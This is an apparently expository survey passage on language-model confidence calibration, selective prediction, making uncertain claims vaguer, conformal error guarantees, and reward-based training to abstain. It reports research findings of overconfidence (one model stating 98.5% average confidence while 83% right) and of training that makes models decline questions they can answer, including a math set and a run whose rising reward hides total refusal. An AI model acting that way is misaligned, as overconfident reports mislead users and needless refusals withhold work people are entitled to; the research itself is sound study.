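The researchers compared models trained to reason with otherwise identical models that were not, and prompts with and without a request to think step by step. On average, reasoning raised precision by 78% but lowered AUROC, the measure of ranking, by 23%. A fall of that size would take a model's AUROC from 0.75 to about 0.58. Calibration improved, but a statistical analysis found no benefit from reasoning beyond the effect of higher accuracy.

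One possible explanation is that after reasoning, a model mostly copies out its conclusion, so the token probabilities reflect its confidence in the copying rather than in the conclusion. Another is that reasoning removes the easy errors and leaves those that are hard to detect by any method.

Correcting poor calibration can also make ranking worse. The method that gave Amit and colleagues the lowest calibration error sorted confidences into bins and replaced each one with its bin's accuracy on other data. If 0.81 and 0.99 fall into the same bin, both might become 0.7, which loses any information in the difference between them. A developer who needs only the share can accept that loss. For finding bad claims, a correction that preserves the order is better, such as temperature scaling, which stretches or compresses all the scores with one formula. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026) note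 in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* that such rescaling improves calibration without making a model any better at choosing which answers to withhold.

### When token probabilities collapse

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, using 685,000 responses to seven sets of science and mathematics questions. The responses came from up to 20 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems and 2,403 on GPQA, a test of expert-level science. They generated ten responses to each prompt and applied four methods to the same responses, so differences in the text could not explain differences between the methods.

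In a separate experiment, the models answered four-option multiple-choice questions with a single letter. After instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, many models put nearly all their probability on one letter whether or not it was right. Müller and colleagues call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. A developer can correct overconfidence by scaling the numbers down, but scaling can't restore the differences between answers if almost every one has a confidence near 1. Mistral's instruction-tuned models mostly did not show this pattern. Among models trained to reason, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early and became polarized.

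Three of the four methods failed on the longer responses. Stated confidence clustered on a few high numbers, which had no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models. P(True) depends on token probabilities, and both shifted towards 1. A third method multiplies the confidences of all the tokens, which makes the result far too low for long responses. At 0.99 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens gets a confidence of about 0.00004, whether or not it is correct.

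Müller and colleagues found that only agreement among final answers tracked accuracy across models and subjects. This result is better than expected from the experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which models lost calibration when they reasoned step by step. The two studies used different models and questions, and for multiple-choice questions Müller and colleagues had the models judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. They also summarize their results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even when confidence is consistently too high, but their calibration plots show a close match as well.

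An earlier paper, *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024), found similar evidence when it tested Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning. After tuning, token probability was a worse guide to which answers to trust, but consistency of meaning across the model's answers was as good a guide as before, or better. Post-training may damage the individual probabilities more than it damages the pattern of answers.

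Measuring agreement also has drawbacks. Müller and colleagues needed ten responses per prompt, and they compared only the final answer in each response, leaving out methods that score separate claims. Their result therefore shows that agreement can indicate whether a conclusion is right, but it does not directly show what share of a biography is wrong.

Agreement also fails when a model repeats the same mistake every time. Abbasli and colleagues scored claims by a weighted average,

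confidence = α × agreement + (1 − α) × self-check

where the self-check came from the model's own words or token probabilities, and they tuned α for each model where they could. On trivia questions, GPT-4o had a calibration error of only 0.006, using agreement alone. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions and false premises, its error was 0.412, using the self-check alone. Agreement did not solve the problem there either: three small models that relied on it entirely had errors between 0.38 and 0.51. Having a model cross-examine GPT-4o's answers for contradictions brought the error down to 0.112. A model that has learned the myth about using a tenth of the brain could repeat it in all ten drafts and get full marks for agreement.

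### Stated confidence in newer models

Müller and colleagues found stated confidence close to worthless, but they tested models much smaller than the leading ones. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 commercial models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question three times, each time stating the probability that its answer was right. The paper used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875.

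Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than honest guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so if it had given every answer a confidence of 0.827, it would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.143. It scored clearly better than that, so its confidences did distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But some of those distinctions were easy. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, and the better models tended to give these a confidence of 25%. Recognizing a hopeless type of question is more like recognizing an unfamiliar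 name than finding one bad claim in a paragraph.

Leading models also differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When the models had only the relevant documents to search, GPT-5.6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it got 83% right. Claude Fable 5's confidence averaged about 92%, and it got 89% right. If each model's 123 answers were claims in one long answer, the share of wrong claims estimated from its average confidence would be 1.5% for GPT-5.6-sol, compared with an actual 17%, and about 8% for Fable 5, compared with an actual 11%.

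Fable 5's confidence was less good at showing which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.72, calculated from the four confidence bands Sánchez reports. The test is small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of how they were written, so the real error rates are probably lower. When Sánchez mixed the relevant documents in with many others, the six models still gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80% or more. Under a provisional rescoring, that share was about half.

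*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well GPT, Claude and Gemini models judge whether texts are faithful to their sources, and found that the newer models' verdicts agreed better with their stated confidence. This shows better consistency but not necessarily better calibration, because a verdict can match the stated confidence and still be wrong.

The disagreement about stated confidence therefore seems to come largely from which models the researchers tested. Confidence ratings improved with model size in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that the larger model of a generation always had the better Brier score. A recent model can still rate its confidence poorly, as Flash-Lite shows. Users can't easily look up how well a model is calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the published reports for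 nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Developers can also train models specifically to state their confidence more accurately, which may change these results.

### What a model can report

A model can now give a useful but rough estimate of how much of a whole answer is wrong. It could tell a user that perhaps a fifth of a biography is wrong, either by comparing several drafts or by averaging confidence scores that a developer has corrected for overconfidence. With the open models of 2024, these estimates were typically off by 10 to 18 percentage points. The best current models may do better, judging by their confidence in short answers, but that is weak evidence about long ones.

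A model's confidence is much less informative about a single claim. In the earlier example of an answer with 20 claims, four of them false, the model could flag the four claims it is least confident in. Flagging at random would catch 0.8 false claims on average. If the scores of true and false claims follow bell curves of equal width, the model would catch about 1.6 at an AUROC of 0.7, the top of the common range for single units in SALT, and about 2.2 at 0.83, the figure for pooled claims in the Llama biographies.

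Even a model that knew exactly how many of its claims were false would miss nearly half of the false ones in the better case. In the worse case, most of the claims it flagged would be true. Low confidence is only weak evidence that a claim is false, though it is a good reason to look the claim up.

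## Withholding, deleting or generalising uncertain claims

A model with a rough confidence for each claim still needs a rule for acting on it. The simplest rule is to withhold any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, which researchers now call selective prediction. Chow (1970) showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* how the error rate of the best such system relates to how often it declines to answer.

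### Risk and coverage

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system by its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the error rate among those answers. The table shows ten invented questions, sorted by the model's confidence. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the model answers that question and all those above it.

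| Confidence | Right? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.90 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.85 | yes | 30% | 0% |
| 0.80 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.70 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.60 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | no | 70% | 29% |
| 0.40 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.30 | no | 90% | 33% |
| 0.20 | no | 100% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Risk generally rises with coverage, but not at every step. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 0.75 lowers coverage but increases risk from 17% to 25%, because it removes two right answers and keeps the high-confidence wrong one.

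The area under the curve (AURC) summarises the trade-off in one number, and lower is better. Here it is roughly the average of the last column, 0.19. It would be 0.11 if the four wrong answers had the lowest confidences, and 0.40 on average if confidences were random. The area also depends on how often the model is right. A model that gets nine questions in ten right averages 0.10 even with random confidences, which is lower than the 0.11 that a perfect ranking gives in this example.

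A developer can base the threshold on the penalty for an error, as the L/(1+L) rule does, or on a target error rate. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the best strategy with a target is to answer as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among those answers below it. With a target of 20%, the system would answer the top six questions.

A system with a very low error target may have to withhold many of its answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied systems that can reject inputs but must never make a mistake. For classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, they constructed a case in which any such system has to reject every input.

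### Refusing a whole answer

Selective prediction suits questions with one-line answers but can discard a long answer that is mostly correct. In the tests reported in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), GPT-5.2's biographies averaged about 50 claims. If each claim is 95% likely to be true and the errors are independent, the chance that a 50-claim biography is entirely correct is under 8%. A model that gave only answers likely to be flawless would therefore refuse to write it, withholding 47 or 48 true claims to avoid two or three false ones.

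Deleting only the doubtful claims avoids most of this waste, but a false claim often contains a true one, which is lost too. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard stated that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Such pictures had existed for nearly two decades, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Goren and colleagues point out that removing the words "very first" would have fixed the error. The telescope has taken pictures of such planets, and a model unsure whether they were the first could have said only that.

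### Making claims less specific

Goren and colleagues call this approach Selective Abstraction. Their version for single claims works in five steps, all carried out by the model that wrote the answer:

1. It splits its answer into claims.
2. It gives each claim a confidence from 0 to 100.
3. For each claim below the threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, ending with no claim at all, and gives each a confidence.
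4. It keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold.
5. It combines the chosen versions into a new text.

The claim that Elsa Varnholt was born in 1871 had a confidence of 0.40. The model might give "in the 1870s" 0.70 and "in the later nineteenth century" 0.92. At a threshold of 0.65 it would write "in the 1870s", and at 0.85 it would write "in the later nineteenth century". If no version met the threshold, it would leave her birth date out.

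To compare this with deletion, Goren and colleagues needed to measure how much information a vaguer claim keeps. They count how many things of the same type a description fits:

information = 1 − log(number that fit the description) / log(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Claims that fit fewer people score higher for information, so "born in London" scores 0.39 and "born in England" scores 0.28. Replacing the first claim with the second keeps about 70% of the information, while deleting it keeps none. Coverage is the total information in the edited answer divided by the total in the original. In a check on 500 descriptions, the scores correlated fairly well (0.75) with scores from an AI agent that estimated the counts by searching the web.

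This formula measures rarity rather than usefulness. A minor prize that three people have won scores higher than a person's nationality, although most readers would rather know the nationality.

The experiments used 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions from LongFact. Software searched Wikipedia for each claim, and risk was the share of claims for which it found no support. People also checked 500 claims. They found that 92% of the claims the software accepted were correct, and that it had accepted 91% of the correct claims.

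The table compares deletion with abstraction for the five models. The two middle columns give the average risk for biographies, as a percentage, over the coverage levels both methods reached (the area under the curve). The last column comes from a separate test on both sets of questions, in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the more useful answer in each of 20 pairs per model, without knowing which method had produced which answer.

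| Model | Deletion | Abstraction | Preferred: edited, tie, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3, 5, 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4% | 44.6% | 18, 2, 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0% | 59.0% | 15, 4, 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 47.0% | 40.3% | 12, 3, 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 45.9% | 41.1% | 10, 7, 3 |

Abstraction had the lower average risk for every model. The largest relative improvement was 35.61%, for GPT-5.2, whose average risk fell by about four percentage points. The mean improvement was 21% on biographies and 13% on LongFact.

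Part of this advantage may come from measuring risk as the share of claims that are false. If two of eight claims are false, risk is 25%. Adding two vague but true claims, such as "she worked in Europe", lowers it to 20% without removing an error. Vague claims count fully in the risk calculation even though they add little to coverage. Deletion adds no claims, so it can't lower risk in this way.

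Goren and colleagues also compared abstraction with six other methods. The closest was to have the model revise each doubtful claim freely, without writing a graded series first. Abstraction improved on this by 7% to 8% on average, and for gpt-oss-120b's biographies there was practically no difference. The other five were:

- asking the model to revise its whole answer;
- repeating that revision up to four times;
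- asking it from the start to be only as specific as its uncertainty allowed;
- merging five separate answers into one;
- having it write an answer and then verify it.

At equal coverage, these five had risks between 4 and 26 percentage points higher on average.

In a smaller test on 36 biographies, telling two models how cautious to be had little effect. The researchers told them to include only information they were at least 10%, 50% or 90% confident about, and all three instructions produced answers with similar risk and coverage. However, the same models could use their confidence scores effectively when they worked claim by claim.

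Those scores were the models' own ratings. On gpt-oss-120b's biographies, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.74. The best score computed from token probabilities reached 0.69, and P(True) reached 0.35, which is worse than chance. Amit and colleagues found that token probabilities did better than stated confidence, but on tasks such as multiplying matrices. Goren and colleagues also had to estimate token probabilities by feeding the separated claims back into the model, which may have made the probabilities less informative. Abstraction still beat deletion by 27% when both relied on token probabilities.

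The extra steps take time. For ten biographies on one graphics processor, gpt-oss-120b averaged 109 seconds without abstraction and 281 seconds with it. The smaller gpt-oss-20b averaged 8.5 seconds without it and 80 with it. Having the models reason for longer took a similar amount of time, 231 seconds for gpt-oss-120b and 89 for gpt-oss-20b, but reduced risk by less than two points for the larger model.

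The judges' preferences in the table roughly follow the models' error rates. The judges strongly preferred the edited answers of the two gpt-oss models, which made the most errors, but preferred GPT-5.2's originals by 12 to 3. In many of those 12 pairs, the two versions were about equally correct and the original had more detail. The sample is small, at twenty pairs per model, and only one person checked the judgments, agreeing with 25 of 30. Still, this is some evidence that caution is worth more when more of an answer is wrong, and that the same procedure can make a mostly sound answer worse.

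### Thresholds that promise an error rate

Suppose a developer wants at most 15% of a model's answers to be wrong, and picks the lowest confidence threshold that meets this target on a sample of checked answers. That threshold can meet the target partly by luck, so the error rate on other answers may be higher. In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), this method and another simple one exceeded a 15% target in 61% to 93% of trials.

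A safer method allows for luck by using an upper bound on the error rate. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which *COIN* (2025) uses to select a threshold, is the highest true error rate that is reasonably compatible with the sample. If 10 of 100 answers above some threshold are wrong, the bound at 95% confidence is about 16%, so the threshold fails the 15% target. If 100 of 1,000 are wrong, the bound is about 12% and the threshold passes. Developers with few checked examples therefore have to set higher thresholds and leave more questions unanswered.

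*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) sets a threshold for deleting claims from long answers. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a set of checked examples to provide a guarantee about new cases. Here, the guarantee is that at least a chosen share of answers, such as 80%, will contain no false claims after the deletions.

Suppose a developer has nine checked biographies. For each one, find the false claim with the highest confidence. Deleting everything up to that confidence would leave only true claims, so call it the biography's safe threshold. Let the nine safe thresholds, in order, be 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. For n examples and an allowed failure rate α, the method uses the one in position

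k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With n = 9 and α = 0.2, k is 8, so the model deletes every claim with a confidence of 0.85 or less.

This works because, if a new biography comes from the same source as the nine others, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall into any of the ten gaps before, between and after theirs. Eight of those gaps are below 0.85, so the edited biography has an 80% chance of being free of errors. With only nine examples, the method can't guarantee more than a 90% chance.

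The guarantee would hold even if the confidence scores were random, but the model would have to delete far more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on GPT-4, checking 50 answers by hand in each of three sets. Only about 25% of the biographies GPT-4 wrote were originally free of false claims. Deleting roughly half of the claims raised this to about 80%. For questions typed into Google, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 points. For mathematics problems, deleting a tenth raised it by the same amount. One shortened biography contained little more than the statement that Zamfir Ralli-Arbore was a Romanian political activist from Bessarabia who lived from 1848 to 1933.

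Goren and colleagues use a similar calculation for abstraction (making uncertain claims more general), but they set a target for the share of claims that are false, rather than the share of answers that contain a false claim. They treat new claims and checked claims as if all came from one shuffled pile. This assumption is doubtful, because errors cluster by subject and thousands of claims may come from only a few dozen biographies. In their tests, the share of false claims was still close to the target on average, with some variation from one set of checked claims to another.

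Jiang, Liu and Van Durme bring such guarantees to short answers in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They sample many answers to a question, group them by meaning and have a model write a vaguer claim that covers several groups. Asked for the largest US city, a model that favours Los Angeles might reply "a coastal city". That is true, since New York is on the coast, but it doesn't name the city.

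### When the promise fails

These guarantees hold only on average. If a quarter of requests concern obscure people, an 80% target could be met even though only 35% of their biographies are free of errors, compared with 95% of those of well-known people. The result also varies with the examples used to set the threshold. When Mohri and Hashimoto split their data at random a thousand times, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

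The guarantees also depend on new questions and answers resembling the checked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, giving models reference texts, such as Wikipedia pages, to write from. When they set the threshold using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to answers by the much smaller Qwen3-4B, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

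In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. The share recovered when they also added enough false claims to the calibration examples, but the thresholds became so strict that many more answers lost all their claims. An empty answer counts as error-free, so a model can meet a demanding target by returning empty answers.

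Changing a model's settings can break a conformal guarantee even when the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, used a form of conformal prediction that returns several options for a multiple-choice question, with a guarantee that the right one is usually among them. They changed only the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability, and the numerical precision of its calculations. When these settings matched the ones used to set the thresholds, eight small models included the right option 90.2% of the time, against a target of 90%. When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. Services change such settings to save memory or run faster, so they should recalculate their thresholds each time.

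Monitoring for a shift in the data may not be enough either. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows mathematically that conformal tests for such shifts can miss drastic ones.

### How readers respond to hedges

A hedge helps only if readers treat the claim with suitable doubt. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether they do. Their 404 participants answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. They seem to have followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

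Where a warning appears also affects how people respond to it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that compared uncertainty marks on single tokens, on relations within an answer and on the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more overall, without helping them detect its errors. Marks on relations made people click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they took the marks as a substitute for checking. Marks on relations and on whole answers also lowered people's confidence in their own final answers.

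A longer explanation can weaken the effect of a hedge. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Their estimates were closer to the truth when the wording matched the model's own confidence.

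Citations can mislead in the same way. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which reviews earlier studies, people tend to trust answers with references, even invented ones, but trust the answers less after checking the references. A source beside a weak claim therefore helps mainly the readers who open it.

None of these experiments compared a hedged claim with a deleted or vaguer one. They suggest that a plain first-person hedge can help when the model's doubts are well founded, but marking every doubtful word may do harm. Deleting claims might also reduce unwarranted trust by making the answer shorter. But an answer without its doubtful claims has no signs of doubt, so readers may think the model knows the subject well.

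### One weak claim or many

If one claim in a sound answer is weak, the model should usually make it less specific. In a biography, "in the 1870s" is nearly as useful to most readers as "in 1871", and the rest of the text can stay the same. If a vaguer version wouldn't be useful, as with the number of moss species Varnholt described, the model can delete the claim. But if the user asked for that detail, the model should look it up, give its best guess with a plain hedge, or say that it doesn't know.

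These repairs work less well when most of the answer is weak. Suppose a threshold keeps 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If 10% of an answer's claims are false, about 4% of the remaining claims will be false. If 70% are false, about 47% of the remaining claims will be false. Confidence scores that fully reflected the model's weak grasp of the subject would prevent this, but current scores are too rough. In the timing test by Goren and colleagues, about 81% of the claims in gpt-oss-120b's biographies lacked support, and abstraction at a threshold of 80 reduced this only to 64%.

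Raising the threshold further removes more errors but soon leaves little information. When Goren and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b what social media would look like in 2035, a threshold of 95 reduced the answer to a single sentence about users meeting online and interacting with software. A biography of Varnholt treated this way might say that she was a European who studied somewhere, wrote something and died in the twentieth century, which could all be true but would tell the reader almost nothing.

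When an answer is uncertain throughout, the model should therefore stop fixing it claim by claim. It could give the two or three facts it is sure of, say once that it knows little else about the person, and offer to search. If it isn't sure of any, it should decline to write the biography.

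## Training models to decline questions they would get wrong

Withholding an answer after the model has written it requires a confidence score, a threshold and often several extra calls to the model. A developer might prefer a model that replies "I don't know" by itself when it should. Researchers have tried to train models to do this with examples of when to decline and with rewards for declining. Both methods can make small models give far fewer wrong answers, but developers get little control over how often the trained model declines.

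### Labelling what the model gets wrong

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked a model every question in a training set and compared its answers with the correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on the correct answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. In one variant, the expression of uncertainty replaces the answer. In another, which needs no answer key, the model answers each question ten times, and the half of the questions on which its answers vary most get the "unsure" label.

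Models trained this way declined 87% to 99% of questions with no good answer, such as those with a false premise, compared with 1% to 35% for the same models after ordinary fine-tuning. This result doesn't show whether the models still answer questions they could get right, since a model that declined everything would score 100%.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of R-Tuning that labels a question "I don't know" if all 256 of the model's sampled answers are wrong. They trained the model on factual questions and then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had solved 83% of these problems before the training, but afterwards it solved 2% and declined 91%.

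The labels also become outdated, because they record what the model got wrong before training, and training changes what it can answer. This is almost inevitable in the original version of R-Tuning, which trains the model on the correct answer and "I am unsure" in the same example. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of fixed labels by adding them to a reward scheme that works without them. If a model had since learned the answer to a question labelled "I don't know", it lost a point for giving that answer. Adding the labels reduced the lead of right answers over wrong ones from 25.6 to 23.2 percentage points, averaged over four tests. A developer could relabel the questions during training, but that would require sampling hundreds of answers per question each time.

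In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to pick only 2.5% of the examples in a fine-tuning set and rewrote their answers as abstentions. Four small models fine-tuned on the edited set declined more unanswerable questions. Deleting such examples or doubling their weight had no consistent effect.

### Three rewards

Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels because it scores the answers the model gives at each stage of training. In TruthRL, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. More generally, let an abstention earn a. If the model has a chance p of being right, an attempt earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the model should answer if

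2p − 1 > a, or equivalently p > (1 + a)/2

When a = 0, the cut-off is 0.5, the same as with an error penalty L of 1. Raising a to 0.5 raises the cut-off to 0.75, the same as with L = 3.

The model never sees p during training. Instead, TruthRL uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several replies to each question and compares them:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

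Training makes a reply more likely when it has a positive advantage, meaning that its reward is above the average for its group. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. In a group with one right answer, three wrong ones and one abstention, the average reward is −0.4, so the abstention becomes more likely. With three right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is 0.4, so the abstention becomes less likely. If the developer instead gives −1 to everything except a right answer, the model soon stops abstaining.

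Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents to read. On CRAG's test questions, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and its right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-reward version got more right than the TruthRL model (60.3%) but also about twice as many wrong (39.5%). The TruthRL model declined 84.5% of the questions that almost no method could answer.

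They also tried other values of a. At −0.5, the model declined 15% of the questions and got 27% wrong. At 0.5, it declined 34% and got 16% wrong. They concluded that 0 was best, but they ranked the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the score that a = 0 trains a model to maximize. If declining a question were worth half a point to the user, the model trained with a = 0.5 would score 51.6 points and the one trained with a = 0 would score 49.2.

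### How sensitive models are to the reward

Smaller models can react much more sharply. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two of them on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" added as an option.

| Reward for abstaining | Cut-off for answering | Granite 3.3 2B declined | Qwen 3 4B declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0% | 0% |
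| −0.25 | 0.375 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 100% | 41% |

Granite's jump may be due to its accuracy before training, which was 47%. If it couldn't distinguish the questions it would get right from the others, it would do best to answer everything while the cut-off was below 0.47 and nothing once the cut-off was higher. Granite came close to this, though the few questions it still answered at a reward of 0 were easier for it than average, and it got about 70% of them right. Qwen started at 67.5% and shifted to declining questions more gradually. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

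On open-ended mathematics, Granite never declined at a reward of −0.25. It had almost never said "I don't know" before training, so there were hardly any abstentions to reinforce. After Jha and colleagues first taught it to abstain with R-Tuning labels, it became extremely sensitive to the reward, declining 26% of the problems at −0.6, 81% at −0.25 and 96% at 0. But after the same preparation on the medical questions, it declined between 4% and 8% at every reward tested. These results suggest that the reward would be hard to choose in advance.

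### Rewarding an explanation of what is missing

When a question lacks the information needed to answer it, the most useful reply is to say what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for x² + y without ever defining y. On unanswerable questions, the model receives a training reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" and another 0.7 if a second model judges that it has correctly identified what is missing. On answerable questions, it receives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining.

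The extra 0.7 lowers how sure the model needs to be that a problem is unsolvable before it should decline. Suppose the model has an even chance of solving the problem if it is solvable. It should then decline only when it is at least 83% sure that the problem is unsolvable, or at least 60% sure if it can explain what is missing.

After training, a model with 3 billion parameters declined 68% of the unanswerable questions in the main test, up from 9%, and correctly explained 55% of them, up from almost none. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, declined 52% and correctly explained 47%. Much of the smaller model's improvement came from a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. After that stage alone, it correctly explained 37%.

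The trained model still declined 20% of the answerable questions, slightly more than before. Without the penalty for needless abstention, it declined 36%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%, but the same training without any unanswerable examples raised it to 67.5%, so learning to decline limited the improvement.

These rewards also don't discourage ordinary guessing. When a model identifies a question as answerable but doesn't have the answer, it loses a point for declining and nothing for answering wrongly. The method is therefore better suited to questions that lack necessary information than to those whose answers the model hasn't learned.

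### Why the answer rate gets stuck

Developers would like to control how often a model answers by adjusting its reward for abstaining. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained three models with different abstention rewards and found that this gave them little control over the answer rate. The table shows the share of questions the models answered on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

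| Reward for abstaining | Cut-off for answering | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 52% | 50% | 74% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 51% | 50% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 47% | 46% | 75% |

Over three question sets, the answer rate varied by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In another test, Qwen2.5 answered nearly every question when abstaining earned −1, the same as an error. When abstaining earned −0.9, the answer rate dropped abruptly, and raising that reward further hardly changed it. Yet at −0.9 the model should decline only if its chance of being right is below 5%.

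The way GRPO compares replies may explain much of this. Suppose a group has one wrong answer, which earns −1, and four abstentions. If an abstention earns 0, the wrong answer has an advantage of −2 and each abstention has +0.5. If an abstention earns −0.9, the gap between the rewards is ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation GRPO divides by, so the advantages are the same. The size of the reward cancels out whenever a group contains only two kinds of outcome. It still matters in groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. This may be why Jha and colleagues saw larger shifts on multiple-choice questions, where even a guess is often right.

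Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* that once a model rarely answers, GRPO treats every error penalty as if it were 1. Suppose a developer sets the penalty L to 4.5 so that the model answers only when its confidence is above 0.82. Once the model rarely answers, the training signal instead favours answering at any confidence above 0.5.

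Their main result concerns a worse failure, in which the model stops answering altogether. Suppose it answers a question with probability s = 1/(1 + e^−v), where training adjusts the internal score v. If the model is right with probability q, training changes v in proportion to

s(1 − s) × [q − L(1 − q) − β(v − v₀)]

The terms q − L(1 − q) are the expected score for answering. The last term is the anchor, a penalty of strength β that developers add to keep the model close to its original behaviour, where v = v₀. Both are multiplied by s(1 − s), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, the rewards therefore barely change its behaviour, and the anchor does little to restore the original behaviour.

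This does harm because the scores for different questions depend on shared parts of the network, so losses on hard questions also lower v for easy ones. If every question had its own v, the model would decline only the questions where answering loses points. Che and colleagues simulated a model that got half its questions right 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, with L = 4.5. Answering everything would average about −1.5 points, declining everything 0, and answering only the easy half about 0.2, but the simulated model ended up declining everything. Its average reward rose towards zero during training, so a developer tracking it would see steady improvement.

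The same thing happened in a real model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. On 500 questions it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter version also almost stopped answering for about 6,000 steps before partly recovering. Training a model on too many questions beyond its knowledge can therefore make it decline questions it would get right.

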